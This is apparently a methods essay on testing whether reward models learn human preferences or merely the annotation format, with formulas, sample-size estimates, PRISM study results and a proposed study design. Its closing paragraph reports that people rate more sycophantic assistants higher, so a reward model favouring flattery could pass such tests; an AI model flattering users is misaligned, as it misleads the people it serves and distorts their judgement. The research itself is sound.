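If annotators judge the same pairs twice in one format, the preference and the format effect are the same both times, so the correlation between the two sets of answers is the share of the variance due to preference and format together. If the second format is different, only the preference stays the same, so the correlation is the share due to preference alone. With correlations of 0.8 within a format and 0.5 between formats, preference accounts for 50% of the variance, format for 30% and error for 20%.

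Now take two reward models, one that has learned only the preference and another that has learned the preference and the format effect together. If everything follows a normal distribution, a model's accuracy at predicting which response people favour is

1 − arccos(r) / π

where r is the correlation between the model's score differences and people's answers.

| What the model has learned | Same format: r | Same format: accuracy | Other format: r | Other format: accuracy |
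|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.71 | 75% | 0.71 | 75% |
| Preference and format effect | 0.89 | 85% | 0.56 | 69% |

The second model wins by 10 points on an ordinary holdout and loses by 6 in the other format.

The calculation assumes the two formats have independent effects. A habit that appears in both would add to the 0.5 and look like preference. Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could perhaps hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning that measurements of one trait have something in common beyond what their methods share. A choice that people must act on would be a stricter check than a second kind of rating, because it has less in common with a comparison.

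Kamakura and Ozer (2007) brought the design to conjoint analysis in *A multi-trait multi-method validity test of partworth estimates*. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts it to 56 AI benchmarks to test whether benchmarks of the same ability rank AI models more similarly than benchmarks of different abilities do.

*Calibration experiments* (Bach, Rigdon and Sarstedt, 2025) describes three difficulties with the design. It needs methods that really differ and an unrelated trait that those methods can also measure. Even when two methods agree fairly well, the design can't show which is more valid. The paper proposes calibration instead, where researchers change the quantity of interest by a known amount or in a known direction and see which method detects the change best. The routes experiment and the invented client use a similar idea, since the researcher sets the goal in advance.

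*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests seven AI judges in this way. Some edits changed the substance of a text in a direction that human annotators had agreed on, while others changed only its register. The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of register but only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance, so a judge can be very consistent and still miss most changes of substance.

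### What two studies of PRISM participants add

Real annotators often give different answers in different formats. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each person talked with four AI assistants at once, then ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, without having to buy one. The same assistant came top in the ranking and the ratings 68.8 per cent of the time, and in the ratings and the stated prices 72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Stated preferences agreed with behaviour, such as which assistant a person wrote to first, only about 30 to 39 per cent of the time.

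Averages were much more stable, and the ranking, the ratings and the bids all put the four assistants in the same order. But because people didn't answer twice in the same format, these figures can't separate the effect of format from ordinary inconsistency. The 68.8 per cent is like the 0.5 correlation in the example above, without the 0.8 to compare it with.

Formats can also disagree because of how researchers define a trait. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the original PRISM data, in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities were to them and then rated responses. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour AI models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a computed measure of it. A researcher with only the computed measures might have concluded that people's stated priorities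 were unrelated to their ratings.

Chen and colleagues also found that people differed consistently in how much weight they gave to features such as length. But people had a median of only six conversations each, too few to estimate individual weights well. Using information about the person improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while using a better pooled model improved them by 1.11 points. A study with few answers per person should therefore calculate its correlations over many pairs of responses, without relying on precise estimates for each person.

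### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose one reward model is right on 72 per cent of pairs and another on 70 per cent, and they disagree on a fifth of the pairs. The other four fifths don't help to show which model is better, because both models are right or both are wrong. For a test on the same pairs, the number needed is about

7.85 × (share of pairs on which the models disagree) / (difference in accuracy)²

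The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2 / 0.02², or about 3,900 pairs. Testing each model on a separate set would require about 8,100 pairs per set.

The formula assumes independent pairs. If each annotator judges 20 pairs and results from the same annotator correlate at 0.05, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 7,700. Pairs that share prompts can raise it further.

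The average format gap combines the results of two tests, so it needs fewer pairs in each. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting an average gap of 2 points takes about 2,000 independent pairs per format, or about 3,800 if each annotator judges 20 pairs.

### A study that combines the tests

The following study is the author's own design, and nobody has run it in this form. Researchers would train one reward model on comparisons and another on separate scores, then test both on new people.

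| Part of the study | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| People | 600 people provide the training data, and 200 others take part only in the tests. |
| Prompts | The test prompts are new, and both responses in a pair come from the same AI system. |
| Formats | Everyone compares 20 pairs and scores the responses in 20 other pairs one at a time, with the order of the two tasks randomised. |
| Delay and repeats | Two weeks later, the 200 test participants judge their 40 pairs again, half in the original format and half in the other. |
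| Choices with consequences | Each test participant chooses between two responses to three everyday questions of her own, and has to act on one of the choices, as in the restaurant experiment. |
| Known preferences | 100 further people make the same kinds of judgement for an invented client with written priorities. |

One person compares the two responses in each pair, and another scores each response separately, so both reward models learn from the same responses. Each format has 12,000 training pairs and 4,000 test pairs. The scores run from 0 to 100 to limit ties. In the comparisons, people also say how much better the chosen response is. In a quarter of the pairs, the responses differ in a single edited feature, such as length or confidence. These features serve as the several traits that Campbell and Fiske's design requires.

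The delay before a repeat is the same in the original format and the other one. If repeats in the original format came sooner, people would remember more of their earlier answers, and the effect of format would look larger than it is.

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for sessions that took 52 minutes on average, or about £10.40 each. At that rate, the first session would cost £8,320 for 800 people, the second £2,080 for 200, and the work for the invented client £1,040. Another half hour for the choices with consequences would add £1,200. The total would be about £12,600, not including recruitment fees, replacements for people who drop out, or the training of two reward models. The responses would have to be short, perhaps 100 words each, for people to judge 40 pairs in under an hour. Specialists judging computer code or medical advice would cost much more.

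### What the results could mean

Before collecting data, the researcher should decide how large a gap would matter. With 4,000 test pairs in each format, the average format gap would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both models predict new people's answers well in both formats, and the choices that people act on. | Preference recovery |
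| Each model does clearly better in its own format, and people repeat their answers more often within a format than between formats. | Format fitting |
| Both models do well in both formats but poorly on the choices that people act on. | The models have learned habits that the two formats share, or people want something else when they have to use the answer. |
| People repeat their answers in both formats, but both models predict them poorly. | Neither: the models have failed to learn the preferences. |
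| People often contradict themselves even within one format. | Neither: there is little stable preference to recover. |

The known-preference group helps explain a gap between comparisons and scores. If comparisons recover the invented client's priorities better, the scores are probably the weaker measurement. If both formats recover them equally well but give different results for people's own preferences, the training method is less likely to be the cause.

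The pairs that differ in one edited feature can show what a model has fitted. Suppose people favour the longer version in comparisons but not when they score each version separately, and only the model trained on comparisons scores longer versions higher. Length would then explain at least part of that model's format gap.

The choices with consequences are the weakest part of the study. With only 600 of them, the study could detect a difference of about 5 points between the two models but not one of 2 points. People would make each choice only once, so the noise ceiling would be unknown. For ethical reasons, the questions would also have to be fairly unimportant, and people may choose differently when more is at stake.

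### Preferences formed while answering

The study could not establish whether people had a preference before anyone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues review evidence that people often construct their preferences as they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. In PRISM, one annotator scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers suggest the reply may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

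Wording can have a similar effect. When PluriHarms prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7 per cent of the differences between their ratings were larger than 30 points out of 100. One annotator gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls a harmfulness score of 100, and an equivalent request a score of 0.

The frequency of constructed preferences is harder to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference constructed on the spot. But they chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the proportions don't apply to annotations in general.

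In the combined study, someone with no preference would contradict herself in both formats. Someone who constructs a preference from whatever the format makes noticeable would repeat her answers within a format but not between formats. So would someone with a settled preference that one format distorted. The study can measure how far her answers depend on the format, but it can't distinguish these two explanations.

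Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. They distinguish this from variation due to wording or presentation order, which a reward model should ignore. A developer has to decide which other differences between contexts matter. If people prefer a detailed answer when they compare two but a brief one when they see it alone, a reward model for an assistant that shows one answer at a time should probably give more weight to the second judgement.

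The first session may also create the preferences that the repeats measure in the second. An annotator who decides in the first session that she likes frank answers may keep liking them because she made that decision. Researchers could give some of the pairs in the second session to a group that had not seen them before, but this would show only whether the earlier questions had changed the average answer.

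People may also show some tendencies in every format and in real use. Kirk and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic assistants, even after allowing for length and other traits. If people favoured flattery when they compared responses, scored them and acted on them, a reward model that had learned to favour it would pass the test for preference recovery, even though people might later regret those choices.
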